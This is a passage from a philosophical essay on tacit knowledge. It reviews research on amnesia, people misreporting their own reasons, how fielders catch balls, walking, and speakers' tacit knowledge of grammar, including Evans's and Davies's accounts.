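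The dispute matters less to the same-standard argument than one might expect. Both sides agree that the cyclist knows something, and both have to separate knowing how to do something from being able to say how. The pasta cook can state completely what she knows how to do. Stanley, meanwhile, allows that people can know truths that hardly anyone could put into useful words. His punch-drunk boxer, for example, can only act out his method and say that this is how he fights a left-hander. If that counts as knowing a truth, then Stanley and Williamson have won largely by making knowledge of truths less intellectual, which is roughly Robert Stalnaker's conclusion.

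### Skill without memory

Some of the best-known evidence that people can learn a skill without learning facts about it comes from people with amnesia. A surgeon treated a patient known as H.M. for severe epilepsy by removing the hippocampus and nearby tissue on both sides of his brain. Afterwards, H.M. could not form new memories of facts or events. Brenda Milner (1962) asked him to trace the outline of a five-pointed star while seeing it only in a mirror, which is hard at first because the hand keeps going the wrong way. H.M. improved over ten trials, although he could not store new facts about how to do the task.

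The evidence extends beyond one man and one task. Neal Cohen and Larry Squire reported in 1980 that a group of amnesic patients learned to read mirror-reversed words as fast as people with normal memories did, and kept the skill for at least three months. Cohen and Squire described the result in Ryle's terms, knowing how and knowing that. Many philosophers have since argued that the brain has one system for facts and another for procedures, that knowing how belongs to the procedural system, and that Stanley and Williamson are therefore wrong.

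Pavese and, separately, Stanley and the neuroscientist John Krakauer reexamined Milner's report. Before each trial, H.M. could not start the task deliberately until someone told him what it was. They conclude that his knowing how to trace the star had a factual part as well as a procedural one. This is a good point about doing the task deliberately, but it cannot explain why he improved, because his instructions were no better on the last trial than on the first. He did not keep whatever improved as a memory of facts. Pavese accepts this and treats what improved as a practical representation of the task that does not involve concepts.

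Amnesia also differs slightly from what Polanyi described. H.M. could not remember his lessons, but Polanyi's cyclist may remember hers very well and still be unable to say what they taught her. Someone else might forget every lesson and yet be able to describe the skill by watching herself perform it. So these patients show that people can acquire a skill without a lasting memory of facts about it, but they provide much less evidence about whether those people could put the skill into words.

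### Misreporting one's own reasons

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, studied people with ordinary memories. In one experiment, interviewers in a shop asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked whether it could have had an effect, nearly everyone said no. In a similar experiment with four different nightgowns, 378 people also tended to prefer items on the right.

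In another experiment, 81 male students memorised a list of word pairs that included "ocean–moon", and later had to name a detergent. Nisbett and Wilson expected the pair to make them more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such cues, memorising the pairs raised the average frequency of the expected answer from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when asked to explain their answers. They said Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

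Nisbett and Wilson also discuss a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and casually set a cord in motion, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Slightly less than a third of them mentioned the hint, even after persistent questioning. Some people had first seen a weight twirling on a cord, a hint Maier had found to be useless. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the swinging cord had helped.

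Nisbett and Wilson conclude from such cases that people explain their own behaviour much as they would explain a stranger's, by thinking of a plausible cause. These explanations are accurate when the real cause is also plausible. This would explain why several of the ballplayers Reed and colleagues questioned gave false accounts of their own skill.

The results do not show how often people get their reasons wrong in general. Nisbett and Wilson say they chose situations in which they expected people to be mistaken. They add that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. It is also hard to judge individuals by an effect that appears only across a group. If 10 per cent of students give the expected word without a cue and 20 per cent give it with one, about half of the cued students who gave it would probably have done so anyway. A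 student who said he thought of Tide because his mother used it may well have been right.

Early critics complained that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report. They also objected to the statistical tests in several of the studies, and a reanalysis of one related experiment found clear evidence that people did have access to their own processes. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people report quite accurately on what they are attending to if they think aloud while doing a task, and that problems arise when experimenters ask afterwards about something the person never attended to. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the sceptical readings of the stocking experiment are wrong about what introspection should be expected to reveal. A shopper might know what she thought about the stockings without knowing what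 caused her to think it.

These criticisms do not overturn the central finding that people miss influences on their choices and readily offer others instead. But being influenced by something one cannot name is different from knowing something one cannot state. A preference for whatever is on the right is a bias, not a skill at judging stockings. Maier's experiment better supports the same-standard argument because participants used the hint to solve a problem, and most could not say that they had.

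### Which tacit knowledge could be written down

*New Work on Tacit Knowledge* (Kiesling, 2010) quotes Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, who thinks Polanyi made tacit knowledge seem more mysterious than it is. In his book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins identifies three obstacles to making knowledge explicit and names a kind of tacit knowledge after each. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a later reply to reviewers, he calls the relational kind the key to separating the three kinds.

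*Relational* tacit knowledge is knowledge that someone could describe if they took the trouble. They may be keeping it secret, or may not realise that a learner needs it. In his early research on scientists trying to copy a new type of laser, Collins found that nobody managed it from the published papers alone. The scientists needed contact with people who had already built one. Much of what they picked up could have gone into the papers if the builders had known it mattered. Any piece of relational knowledge could in principle be written down, though perhaps not all of it at once.

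*Somatic* tacit knowledge depends on the human body. Collins's example, like Polanyi's, is balancing on a bicycle. Scientists can write this kind of knowledge down too, as the bicycle rule shows, but a rider can't use the rule because she falls faster than she can calculate. Collins points out that on a small asteroid, where gravity is very weak and a bicycle would take a long time to fall over, she might be able to balance by following it. So balancing can be described, but people think too slowly to use the description on Earth.

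Tsoukas thinks tacit knowledge is essentially ineffable, and he criticises the many management writers who treat it as knowledge that has yet to be made explicit. He is right that reading a description of cycling does not make anyone a cyclist. But it does not follow that nobody can describe what a cyclist does, and a complete description would be explicit knowledge even if it taught nobody to ride.

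Riding in traffic also takes *collective* tacit knowledge. A cyclist has to judge whether a driver will give way, and drivers' habits differ from city to city. Knowing what is acceptable to say in a conversation takes the same kind of knowledge. Collins locates this knowledge in society. According to Taber's *Personal or Collective Knowledge* (2013), he compares the people in a society to the neurones in a brain, and describes individuals as parasites on what the society knows. Collins thinks that nobody knows how to write collective knowledge down, and he bases his doubts about machines on this kind of knowledge. Even if the traffic customs of a single city would fit in a long book, the book would soon be out of date, and a cyclist who had memorised it would still have to decide what to do when a driver did something that was not in it.

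## Walking and catching

Filming a skilled person can sometimes show whether she has a rule or a model in her head, which asking her what she does will not. Someone who follows a rule should move differently from someone who works out a trajectory. Catching suits this method well because researchers can calculate where the ball was at each moment and what the catcher must have seen, then check which account fits the way she ran.

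### The fielder's angle of gaze

In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman worked out what a fielder sees when a ball comes straight towards her. Suppose there is no air resistance, and the ball starts and finishes its flight at the height of her eyes. If it stays in the air for a time *T*, its height after a time *t* is

*y* = ½*gt*(*T* − *t*)

which is zero at the start and at the end, as it should be. The ball moves horizontally at a constant speed *v*, so if she is standing exactly where it will land, its horizontal distance from her is *v*(*T* − *t*). The tangent of the angle α at which she looks up is the height divided by this distance:

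tan α = ½*gt*(*T* − *t*) / *v*(*T* − *t*) = *gt*/(2*v*)

The time remaining cancels out, so the tangent rises at a constant rate, about 0.245 per second for a horizontal speed of 20 metres per second. Her gaze keeps rising even while the ball is coming down, although the angle increases more and more slowly. If the ball left at 45 degrees, she looks up at 14 degrees after one second, 26 after two and 36 after three.

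A fielder in the wrong place sees the ball move differently. The table gives the tangent for the same ball, which is in the air for about 4.1 seconds.

| Time (seconds) | Ball will land 5 m in front of her | Ball will land where she is | Ball will land 5 m behind her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.227 | 0.245 | 0.267 |
| 2 | 0.438 | 0.491 | 0.558 |
| 3 | 0.597 | 0.736 | 0.958 |

If the ball is going to fall short, the tangent rises by less each second and eventually drops. If it is going over her head, the tangent rises by more each second.

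The result also holds for a running fielder. If she runs in at a constant speed *w* and reaches the landing place when the ball does, the gap between them closes at *v* + *w*, and the tangent is *gt*/2(*v* + *w*). At a running speed of 5 metres per second, the tangent rises steadily by 0.196 per second. Chapman suggested that fielders run so as to keep this rate constant, which takes them to the ball. They would not need to know the ball's speed, its launch angle or the strength of gravity, or to calculate a trajectory.

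Air resistance matters a good deal for real balls. McLeod and Dienes (1996), in *Do Fielders Know Where to Go to Catch the Ball*, used one ball that would have gone about 46 metres without air resistance but went only 36. They also noticed that Chapman's proposal is circular. Only one rate of increase goes with a constant running speed, and a fielder would have to know already where and when the ball will land to pick it out.

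Their solution is to let the tangent rise at any constant rate. Suppose the fielder starts running while the tangent is rising, and from then on keeps it rising steadily. When the ball comes down to eye level, the tangent is still positive and finite. Since the tangent is the ball's height divided by its horizontal distance, the distance must shrink to zero along with the height, so the ball arrives at her eyes. The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the flight, so it still holds with air resistance. She will usually have to vary her running speed, and she will miss the ball if she cannot run fast enough.

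### How fielders run

McLeod and Dienes filmed six skilled catchers, five of them cricketers, while a bowling machine 45 metres away fired about 50 balls at each. A ball could come down anywhere from 10 metres in front of the fielder to 10 metres behind him. On long runs fielders accelerated all the way, and on short ones they sped up and then slowed down, so Chapman was wrong that fielders run at a constant speed. But the tangent did rise at an almost constant rate, and in a sample of 42 catches its acceleration differed reliably from zero in only three.

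The fielders were also still moving when they caught the ball, unless they had only a metre or two to run. McLeod and Dienes then fired the ball higher, so it took about four seconds instead of three to land in much the same area. The fielder ran more slowly and again arrived at the same time as the ball, although a fielder who knew where it would land could have gone there and waited. McLeod and Dienes conclude that fielders use a method that gets them to the right place without knowing in advance where it is. They admit that they did not directly test whether fielders know the landing place, and a fielder might know it but not use it.

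Other researchers doubted that people could follow such a rule, because people are poor at judging acceleration by eye. McBeath, Shaffer and Kaiser (1995), in *How Baseball Outfielders Determine Where to Run to Catch Fly Balls*, proposed that a fielder runs so that the ball seems to climb in a straight line against the background. If its path starts to curve downwards, the ball will drop in front of her, and if it curves upwards, the ball will pass over her. Unlike acceleration, such curves are easy for people to see. The rule doesn't help with a ball coming straight at the fielder, because its image moves straight up and down wherever she stands, and McBeath and his colleagues point out that outfielders do find those balls harder.

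In their first experiment, 71 per cent of 28 running paths curved as the straight-line rule predicts. In the second, with a camera on the fielder's shoulder, a straight line accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in the ball's apparent path in a typical catch. However, each experiment used only two students. In the same recordings, a steady rise in the tangent accounted for more than 99 per cent of the tangent's variation, so the data fit both rules. *The optic trajectory is not a lot of use* argues that fielders in a later experiment by Shaffer and McBeath also appear to have followed the tangent.

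Philip Fink, Patrick Foo and William Warren tested the theories against each other by having eight baseball players and four softball players wear headsets and chase virtual fly balls (Brown University, 2010). The researchers changed the vertical motion of some balls in mid-flight so that they no longer obeyed physics. The players' running fitted the tangent rule, but not the straight-line rule or the idea that players predict a landing place from a mental model of the ball's trajectory.

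The mistakes of real players are also some evidence that they use a visual rule, and they show that the rule doesn't work for every ball. *Paradoxical pop-ups* (McBeath, Nathan and colleagues, 2008) describes very high balls whose spin makes their paths form loops or sharp points near the top. Even professionals stagger about underneath them. A player who kept correcting her position by what she saw would be drawn first one way and then the other, whereas a player with a good internal model of spinning balls ought to do better.

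### What catchers think they see

Some philosophers and psychologists suspect that people know more about their skills than they can say in an interview. To make this easier, Reed and colleagues explained what an angle of gaze is and asked 24 students to imagine how theirs would change as they watched a ball thrown from 8 metres away. The students were mostly right about balls that would fall short or pass overhead, but scored only 28 per cent for a ball caught in front of the eyes. Most said their gaze would go up and then down, as the ball does. They were as confident about this as about their correct answers, and the skilled ball players did no better than the others.

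In another experiment, nine students caught real balls while paying attention to their gaze, and immediately afterwards chose one of seven descriptions of how it had moved. Film showed that when they caught the ball at eye level, their gaze had risen throughout, at a decreasing rate. For the catch closest to eye level, one student chose that description, six said that their gaze had gone up and then stayed level, and two said that it had dropped sharply at the last moment. The six were close, because the rise is slow towards the end, although Reed and colleagues cite evidence that catchers respond to changes this small. The other two reported the opposite of what had happened, and would have missed the ball if they had run so as to make their gaze drop.

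So the catcher's skill is tacit in a strong sense, because it depends on something she could easily notice but may sincerely deny a moment later. Reed and colleagues suppose that connections between her neurons turn a change in gaze directly into a change in running speed. They do not think she has the rule stored as a sentence she cannot get at. They describe an artificial network that works this way. Peter McLeod and B. Maass gave it the changing angle of gaze as input and used its output as acceleration. They repeatedly kept the versions that got closest to the ball and recombined them. After about 50 rounds, the network ran so that its angle of gaze rose at a decreasing rate, though nobody had programmed that rule into it.

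### Expecting things to fall

A catcher has to run to the right place and close her hand at the right time. Nerves and muscles are too slow for her to wait until she feels the ball, so she has to act on an estimate of the time left. The simplest estimate is the ball's distance divided by its current speed. As Le Séac'h, Senot and McIntyre explain, this gives too long a time for a ball that is speeding up, and people catching falling balls are more accurate than that. Lacquaniti and Zago (2001) conclude that an internal model of gravity sets the timing of the muscles, while a model of the ball's expected momentum sets how strongly they tense.

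Joseph McIntyre and colleagues tested this on astronauts in orbit, where a ball keeps the speed it starts with. According to *Does the Brain Model Newton's Laws?* (Faint, 2001), the astronauts had to catch a 400-gram ball launched downwards from 1.6 metres above the hand at 0.7, 1.7 or 2.7 metres per second. On Earth, people began to rotate the forearm about 200 milliseconds before the ball arrived. In orbit, activity in the muscles that prepare for the impact peaked too early.

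A catcher who still expected Earth's gravity would make this mistake. Suppose she moves when she expects the ball to arrive in 0.2 seconds. A ball that is falling at 0.7 metres per second, and speeding up as it would on Earth, covers

0.7 × 0.2 + ½ × 9.81 × 0.2² = 0.34 metres

in that time, so she moves when it is 34 centimetres away. In orbit, the ball takes 0.48 seconds to cover that distance, and she is more than a quarter of a second early. At 2.7 metres per second, she would be early by only 0.07 seconds.

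The astronauts did not quickly get used to this. In later trials they still made the early movement, though it was smaller and a second movement followed just before the impact. McIntyre and colleagues think the cabin's floor, ceiling and overhead lights encouraged the mistake. Gravano, Lacquaniti and Zago (2021) mention anecdotes about novice astronauts who unconsciously expected an object that slipped from their hand to fall. *In space, the brain continues to anticipate gravity* (Focus on Belgium, 2026) reports a study led by Philippe Lefèvre in which astronauts still gripped objects more tightly than necessary after months on the International Space Station. This is weaker evidence than the catching results, because a person might grip tightly just to be careful.

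It is less clear how much of a model these people have. Senot, Zago and colleagues (2012) note in *When Up Is Down in 0g* that people respond slightly earlier to a ball from above than to one from below, whether or not it is accelerating. This difference reversed on aircraft flights that produce about 20 seconds of weightlessness at a time. A fixed expectation about balls in the upper part of the catcher's view would not easily explain such a fast reversal, and Senot and colleagues suggest that signals from the balance organs of the inner ear help to set the expectation. But the catcher may expect little more than that things speed up on their way down, which is a very small part of Newton's mechanics. Opponents of internal models hold that current visual information can guide the hand all the way to the ball. The usual answer is that this information is always slightly out of date by the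 time the muscles respond, so the catcher must somehow allow for the ball's acceleration in the meantime.

The two sets of experiments are compatible. A fielder has several seconds to correct her run and can do so by following a visual rule, but the last fifth of a second before the catch leaves no time for corrections. She may well run without any model of the ball's flight and then close her hand with the help of a crude expectation about gravity.

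This matters for any account, such as Freeborn's, that says understanding requires an internal model. If the running fielder just keeps an angle rising steadily, she has no model from which to predict where the ball will land. Freeborn's example of tacit understanding would then not meet his definition, at least with respect to the landing place.

Freeborn could reply that the fielder understands something other than where the ball will land. Researchers quoted by Scientific American say that a fielder does not know exactly where the ball will land but does know whether she can reach it. The rise of her gaze is a good guide to that. But if one signal that varies with the outcome counts as an internal model, then so does the metal strip in a thermostat, which bends as the room warms up. Freeborn could instead appeal to her expectation of gravity. This is a better candidate for a model, but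 it helps her predict when the ball will reach her hand, not where to run. How she catches the ball does not settle whether she understands its flight, but anyone who thinks she does, even without a model of it, will have to give up the requirement that understanding involves an internal model.

### Rhythm without the brain

An adult can walk across a room while thinking about something else, and the spinal cord partly explains why. In 1911 Thomas Graham Brown cut the spinal cords of cats so that no signal from the brain could reach the hind legs. He also cut the nerves that carry sensation from the legs, yet the muscles that bend and straighten the ankle still contracted in turn. He proposed that the spinal cord contains two groups of neurons that inhibit each other. When the active group tires, the other becomes active and silences it. Physiologists now call such a circuit a central pattern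 generator.

The brain can control such a circuit with a very simple signal. In 1966 Mark Shik, Fyodor Severin and Grigori Orlovsky disconnected the upper part of a cat's brain and passed a current through a small region of the midbrain. The cat walked on a treadmill. As they increased the current, the cat began to trot and then gallop, though the current did not specify the order of the leg movements.

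The evidence about people is less direct. In the 1990s Milan Dimitrijevic and colleagues applied steady electrical stimulation to the spinal cords of people whose injuries had cut off all control from the brain, and recorded rhythmic, step-like activity in their leg muscles. But people with such injuries do not walk unaided again, whereas cats with a severed spinal cord can relearn to step on a treadmill. Walking on two legs probably depends more on the brain than walking on four, because balancing is much harder.

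Getting around also takes more than a rhythm. Someone crossing a room has to avoid toys on the floor and stop at the top of the stairs, which infants take months to learn.

### Steps, falls and gaps

In a study published in 2012, Karen Adolph, a psychologist at New York University, and her colleagues filmed infants aged 12 to 19 months in free play to measure how much they practice walking. On average, the infants took 2,368 steps and fell 17 times an hour. At that rate, an infant who is active for six hours a day would take about 14,000 steps and fall 100 times. The infants walked along winding paths, often stopping after a few steps. Those with more walking experience took more steps and fell less.

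In a 2000 paper, Adolph tested a version of the idea that frequent falls teach infants that drops are dangerous. She put nine-month-old infants at the edge of an adjustable gap, up to 90 centimetres wide, with an attractive toy on the far side and an experimenter ready to catch them. Each infant faced the gap both sitting, a posture familiar for months, and crawling, which was much newer. When sitting, they judged well how far they could lean and mostly refused to reach across gaps that were too wide. When crawling, the same infants went over the edge of gaps they had no chance of crossing.

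Adolph found something similar when she observed infants on slopes over many months. New crawlers went straight down steep slopes, and after weeks of practice they learned to avoid them. When the same infants began to walk, they walked over the edge of those slopes. Adolph argues that infants learn to balance in a particular posture, and that little of this learning carries over to the next one. A sitting infant pivots about her hips, while a crawling infant must keep her weight over her hands and knees. The crawling infant also uses different muscles, sees the ground from a different height, and needs to notice different things about it.

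David Witherington and colleagues found a less sharp break between crawling and walking. In 2005 they tested new walkers on a "visual cliff", a deep drop covered by strong glass. The infants generally avoided it, as if they had kept the wariness they had as crawlers. Adolph's gaps and slopes seem a better test of what infants do at a real edge, since an infant on the visual cliff can feel that the glass will hold her. But Adolph's results may show only that new crawlers and walkers cannot yet act on a wariness they already have, perhaps because moving at all takes most of their attention.

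If Adolph is right, walking, unlike catching, is an example of a skill that people acquire piecemeal. Each part covers a range of cases, because the sitting infants could judge widths they had not met before, but an infant cannot use in one posture what she has learned in another. However, this is evidence only about learning. Most adults avoid a dangerous drop whether they are walking or crawling, perhaps because the separate parts have eventually come under a more general rule.

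### Machines that walk down a slope

In *Passive Dynamic Walking* (1990), the engineer Tad McGeer showed how much of walking a body can do without such learning. His machine, which had legs with curved feet, walked down a gentle slope once he set it going. No motor drove its legs forward, and no sensors or computer controlled its steps. While one leg supported the machine, the other swung forward like a pendulum. The drop in height at each step replaced the energy lost when a foot hit the ground.

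The walking was also stable, in that small disturbances died away over the next few steps. McGeer explained this with a simpler object, a wheel that has spokes but no rim and rolls downhill from one spoke to the next. Suppose all its weight is at the hub. If ω is its rate of turning just after one spoke lands, the rate just after the next one lands is given by

ω²(next) = cos²θ × (ω² + *c*)

where θ is the angle between spokes and *c* is what the wheel gains by rolling downhill through one step. Each impact reduces ω² by the factor cos²θ. A wheel with eight spokes has an angle of 45 degrees between them, and the factor is one half. When ω² equals *c*, the gain and the loss balance and the wheel keeps a steady speed. If someone pushes it so that ω² is 40 per cent above *c*, it will be 20 per cent above after the next step, then 10, then 5. If it is moving too slowly, it speeds up in the same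 way, as long as it still has enough speed to get over the next spoke. The wheel returns to the steady speed although it has no record of that speed and no way of comparing its own with it.

People also walk on level ground, where gravity does not supply the energy. In 2005 Steven Collins, Andy Ruina and colleagues described two-legged robots based on passive walkers but with small motors. The most efficient used about as much energy per unit of weight and distance as a person does. The researchers estimated that Honda's Asimo, a humanoid robot whose motors control its joints throughout each step, used about 16 times as much. It is hard to see how a person could use so little energy if her muscles had to force her legs along a planned path, so the mechanics of her body probably produce part of the motion, much as they do in the more efficient robots.

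Passive walkers are nevertheless very limited. They need a suitable slope, and a large bump will knock them over. A passive walker will walk off the edge of a table because nothing in it responds to what is ahead. McGeer's machine has nothing like whatever Adolph's sitting infants use to judge the width of a gap.

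## Tacit knowledge of language

Fluent speakers make fine distinctions that they cannot explain. "Who do you want to help?" can mean either "Who would you like to give help to?" or "Who would you like to do the helping?" In casual speech "want to" often becomes "wanna", but for most speakers "Who do you wanna help?" has only the first meaning. Linguists usually explain this by where a name would go in the answer. In "I want to help Beth", nothing comes between "want" and "to". In "I want Beth to help", the name comes between them, and the empty position it leaves in the question apparently still prevents the contraction.

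Speakers also interpret pronouns by rules they may be unable to state. In "When she came in, Ann was laughing", "she" can be Ann, but in "She was laughing when Ann came in", it has to be someone else. The difference depends on how the words group together. In the second sentence "she" is the subject of a clause that contains Ann's name, and in the first it is not. A speaker who tries to justify the difference may instead suggest that a pronoun cannot come before the name it stands for, but the first sentence breaks that rule.

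Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, points out that after a few examples of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, people without any training can sort new ones with impressive consistency. They can't explain how they do it. They hear a sentence and simply find themselves believing that it is all right. Speakers are much like the ball catcher in this respect.

### Two wugs

The plural of "cat" ends in an *s* sound, the plural of "dog" ends in a *z* sound, and the plural of "glass" adds a syllable. Many adults form these plurals correctly without ever having noticed the difference. A child who says "dogs" may only be remembering a word she has heard, so Berko (1958), in *The Child's Learning of English Morphology*, used made-up words. She showed children a picture of a birdlike animal and told them it was a wug. Then she showed them two and let them finish a sentence that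 called for "wugs", a word they had never heard.

Nineteen preschoolers and 61 first-graders in Massachusetts took the full test, and another 14 preschoolers took half of the items on word endings. The children were between four and seven years old. The answers of 12 adults, all college graduates, served as the standard.

| Plural | Ending it needs | Children who got it right (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
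| wugs | *z* sound | 91 |
| luns | *z* sound | 86 |
| kras | *z* sound | 79 |
| tasses | extra syllable | 36 |
| nizzes | extra syllable | 28 |
| glasses (a real word) | extra syllable | 91 |

Most of the children could add an ending to a word they had just met, so they knew something more general than a set of memorised plurals. But they did not have the adult rule. They knew "glasses", yet most of them said "two tass" with conviction, although Berko had modelled "tass" on "glass". Similarly, 73 per cent could produce "melted", but only 33 per cent could produce "motted" from the invented verb "mot".

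The experimenter accidentally said "rang" when telling one child about a bell, and the child then told her that it "ringed". When she corrected him, he replied that this was what he had said. She asked him what that was, and he said "ringed" again.

Berko considered two ways to describe the rule the children did have. They might have had a plural rule with two parts, adding an *s* sound after some consonants and a *z* sound everywhere else. Or they might have only ever added a *z*, which the general habits of English pronunciation turned into an *s* after a *k* or a *t*. Both descriptions give the same plurals, and Berko preferred the second because it is simpler. Derwing later tested 112 children aged three to nine with much the same method and, in *Rule learning and the English inflections*, reported grounds for eliminating most of the competing theories of the plural. But the general difficulty,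 that different rules can produce the same results, became the main objection to Noam Chomsky's account of language.

### Chomsky's grammar and Quine's schoolboys

Chomsky holds that every speaker tacitly knows the grammar of her language. A grammar, in his sense, is a finite set of rules that determines which strings of words are sentences and how their parts fit together. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* sets out several arguments for crediting speakers with such knowledge, and the best known starts from new sentences. People understand sentences that they have never met, and there is no limit to how many, so they must work them out from something finite that they already have. (Chomsky also claimed that children are born knowing the principles common to all human languages. That is a separate claim, and nothing here depends on it.)

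But people's speech might fit the rules of a grammar that is not stored in them, just as a cyclist's steering may fit the bicycle rule.

In 1970, W. V. Quine distinguished rules that *fit* what people do from rules that *guide* it. He imagined two systems of English grammar, one in the old Latin style and one modern, that allow exactly the same sentences. The boys in one Danish school learn English by the first system, and the boys in another learn it by the second. They all end up sounding alike, so both systems fit all the boys, but each guides only the boys who were taught it. We know which rules guide which boys because we know which lessons they had. Native speakers had no such lessons and cannot report any rules, so it is unclear what would make it true that one system guides them and the other merely fits.

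Chomsky thought that in every science the evidence fails to single out one theory, and that linguists may use any relevant evidence, including facts about learning and the brain. Quine had not ruled out such evidence. He wanted to know what speakers are disposed to do, besides accepting some strings of words and rejecting others, that could decide between the two systems.

### Ten names and ten predicates

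Gareth Evans gave an answer in 1981, using a language small enough to write out in full. It has ten names and ten predicates, and each sentence combines one predicate with one name, so there are 100 sentences. The name *a* stands for John and the predicate *F* means "is bald", so *Fa* means that John is bald.

One theory of this language is a list of 100 entries, each giving the meaning of a sentence. Another has 21 principles: ten for the names, ten for the predicates, and one for combining them. On the second theory, the meaning of *Fa* has to be derived:

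1. *a* names John.
2. *F* is true of something if and only if it is bald.
3. A sentence is true if and only if its predicate is true of whatever its name stands for.

So *Fa* is true if and only if John is bald. The two theories agree on every sentence, just as Quine's two grammars do.

Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, explains how Evans told them apart. Evans treated tacit knowledge as a matter of what causes a speaker to understand as she does. If she has the list, 100 separate states in her underlie her understanding, one for each sentence. If she has the principles, there are only 20, one for each word. Each sentence draws on two of them, and each of them serves ten sentences. (There are 20 states for 21 principles because the combining principle gets no state of its own. Evans defines the state for a name as a readiness to put it together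 with any predicate the speaker understands, so the combining is already built in.)

The two speakers agree about all 100 sentences today, but they would not go on agreeing if something changed.

| What happens | Speaker with the list | Speaker with the principles |
|---|---|---|
| She learns the meaning of one sentence with a new name in it | She understands that sentence | She understands all ten sentences with that name |
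| Illness destroys one of her states | She loses one sentence | She loses all ten sentences with a certain word |
| Someone corrects her about whom *a* stands for in *Fa* | She reinterprets one sentence | She reinterprets ten |

If a speaker with the list lost ten random sentences at once, the chance that they would all share a word would be about one in 870 billion.

The last row of the table comes from Martin Davies, who saw that the pattern of loss can mislead. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) retells his example of a speaker who stores all 100 meanings separately, in a grid with a row for each name and a column for each predicate. Nutrients are supplied along the rows and columns. If the supply to John's row fails, she loses every sentence about John, just as if she had forgotten his name. But her knowledge is still a list, because correcting one entry leaves the other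 nine in its row unchanged.

According to the same essay, someone could probably devise a grid that passes this test too. That may be so, but if correcting one entry always led to the right corrections along the row, the grid would be doing what the principles do, and the claim that it was only a list would be hard to defend.

Davies turned the idea into a general condition. Where a rule covers many performances, a person has tacit knowledge of the rule only if a single state or mechanism in her, a "causal common factor", helps to produce all of them. If each performance has a separate cause, she merely conforms to the rule. Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that some language models meet a slightly relaxed form of this condition.

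This answers Quine in principle. Two grammars that allow the same sentences may still lead to different predictions about what a speaker will learn, forget and revise together. Neurologists have looked for such patterns in patients. In 1997 Michael Ullman and colleagues reported that people with Alzheimer's disease had more trouble with irregular past tenses such as "dug" than with regular ones, while people with Parkinson's disease had more trouble with regular ones and with invented verbs. We would expect this if people remember "dug" and build "looked" by rule. Two years later Marc Joanisse and Mark Seidenberg produced a similar split by damaging a single artificial network in two different ways. The pattern therefore does not prove that there are two mechanisms, and such evidence is much harder to interpret for real languages than for Evans's invented one.

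Wright also asks why, if we find that one state underlies all ten sentences about John, we should say that the speaker tacitly knows whom *a* stands for. We could keep the list of 100 meanings and add, as a plain fact about her brain, that one state is involved in ten of them. In *Tacit Knowledge* (1997), Alexander Miller replies that Wright's alternative presupposes the account it is supposed to replace. The same-standard argument does not depend on who is right, because Wright's complaint concerns how to describe the shared state, and he accepts that evidence from learning and loss would be highly significant.

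### Cut off from belief

Stich doubts that such states are beliefs. He calls them "subdoxastic", meaning below the level of belief, and compares them with the states involved in seeing depth. If a person looks at two identical patterns of random dots, one with each eye, she sees a flat surface. If an experimenter shifts a patch of dots sideways in one pattern, the patch seems to stand out or sink back. Her visual system has registered the size of the shift, but she is unaware of the shift, and it would be odd to say that she believed there was one.

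He finds two differences between these states and beliefs. People can normally say what they believe, but they cannot state the rules of their grammar. Beliefs also combine to yield new beliefs. Suppose a linguist believes that if English has a certain rule, then Chomsky is wrong. If she came to believe that English has the rule, she would conclude that Chomsky is wrong. But she may have used the rule to understand every sentence she has heard since she was three without drawing that conclusion, and she may even spend her career arguing that English has no such rule.

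The two differences need not go together. *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, a later essay that shares its title with Stich's paper, describes someone who is ready to judge that a rule of syntax holds and believes that if it holds then Chomsky is mistaken, but is not disposed to infer that he is. Most of us would probably call her irrational, and that criticism makes sense only if she believes the rule. Nobody would call the linguist irrational for failing to reason from a rule that is merely stored in her.

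Evans agreed with Stich that tacit knowledge of grammar is not belief, although he kept the word "knowledge". He contrasted a person who believes that some food is poisonous with a rat that has learned to avoid it. The person may leave the food alone, warn her family, serve it to an enemy, or eat a little every day to build up resistance, while the rat only leaves it alone. Tacit knowledge of a grammatical rule is like the rat's state because it serves only one purpose, speaking and understanding the language.

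So if knowledge requires belief, speakers do not know their grammar. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* goes further and denies that they have any form of knowledge of it, because the rules play no part in their reasons for anything. In 1969 Thomas Nagel had tried to bring this knowledge closer to ordinary knowledge. He argued that when someone states a grammatical rule clearly, speakers often recognise it from the inside, as a patient in psychoanalysis may come to recognise a motive. Stich doubted that speakers could do this with most of the rules linguists propose, because the rules are too technical. Chomsky came to think the word "know" unimportant and offered "cognize" to anyone who objected to it.

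The objection does less damage to the claim that speakers *understand*. In an example from Ernest LePore, discussed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cinderella hears someone shout "It's almost midnight!" She believes that it is almost midnight, wants to be home by then, and runs. The meaning of the sentence combines with her other beliefs and her desires, and she could tell anyone who asked what she had heard. Only the rules she used to get from the sounds to the meaning are cut off from the rest of her mind.

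So we should distinguish understanding sentences from understanding the grammar of English. An ordinary speaker grasps how the meaning of a sentence depends on its parts, at least in the sense that she can say how the meaning would change if the parts did. If "Ann chased Beth" becomes "Beth chased Ann", she knows who is running away. She can answer the same kind of question about any number of sentences nobody has said before, and Woodward thinks a person with a good explanation can answer questions of this kind. But she cannot say what would follow if English had different rules, and in that sense she understands very little about its grammar.

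This example is firmer support than catching for the premise that tacit competence can be understanding, because the speaker can state and reason with what her tacit rules give her. A critic may say that Cinderella understands *because* of those connections with belief and desire, and that a machine without them would not. But that is no longer an objection to the machine's rules being tacit, because Cinderella's are too.

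### Verbs as islands

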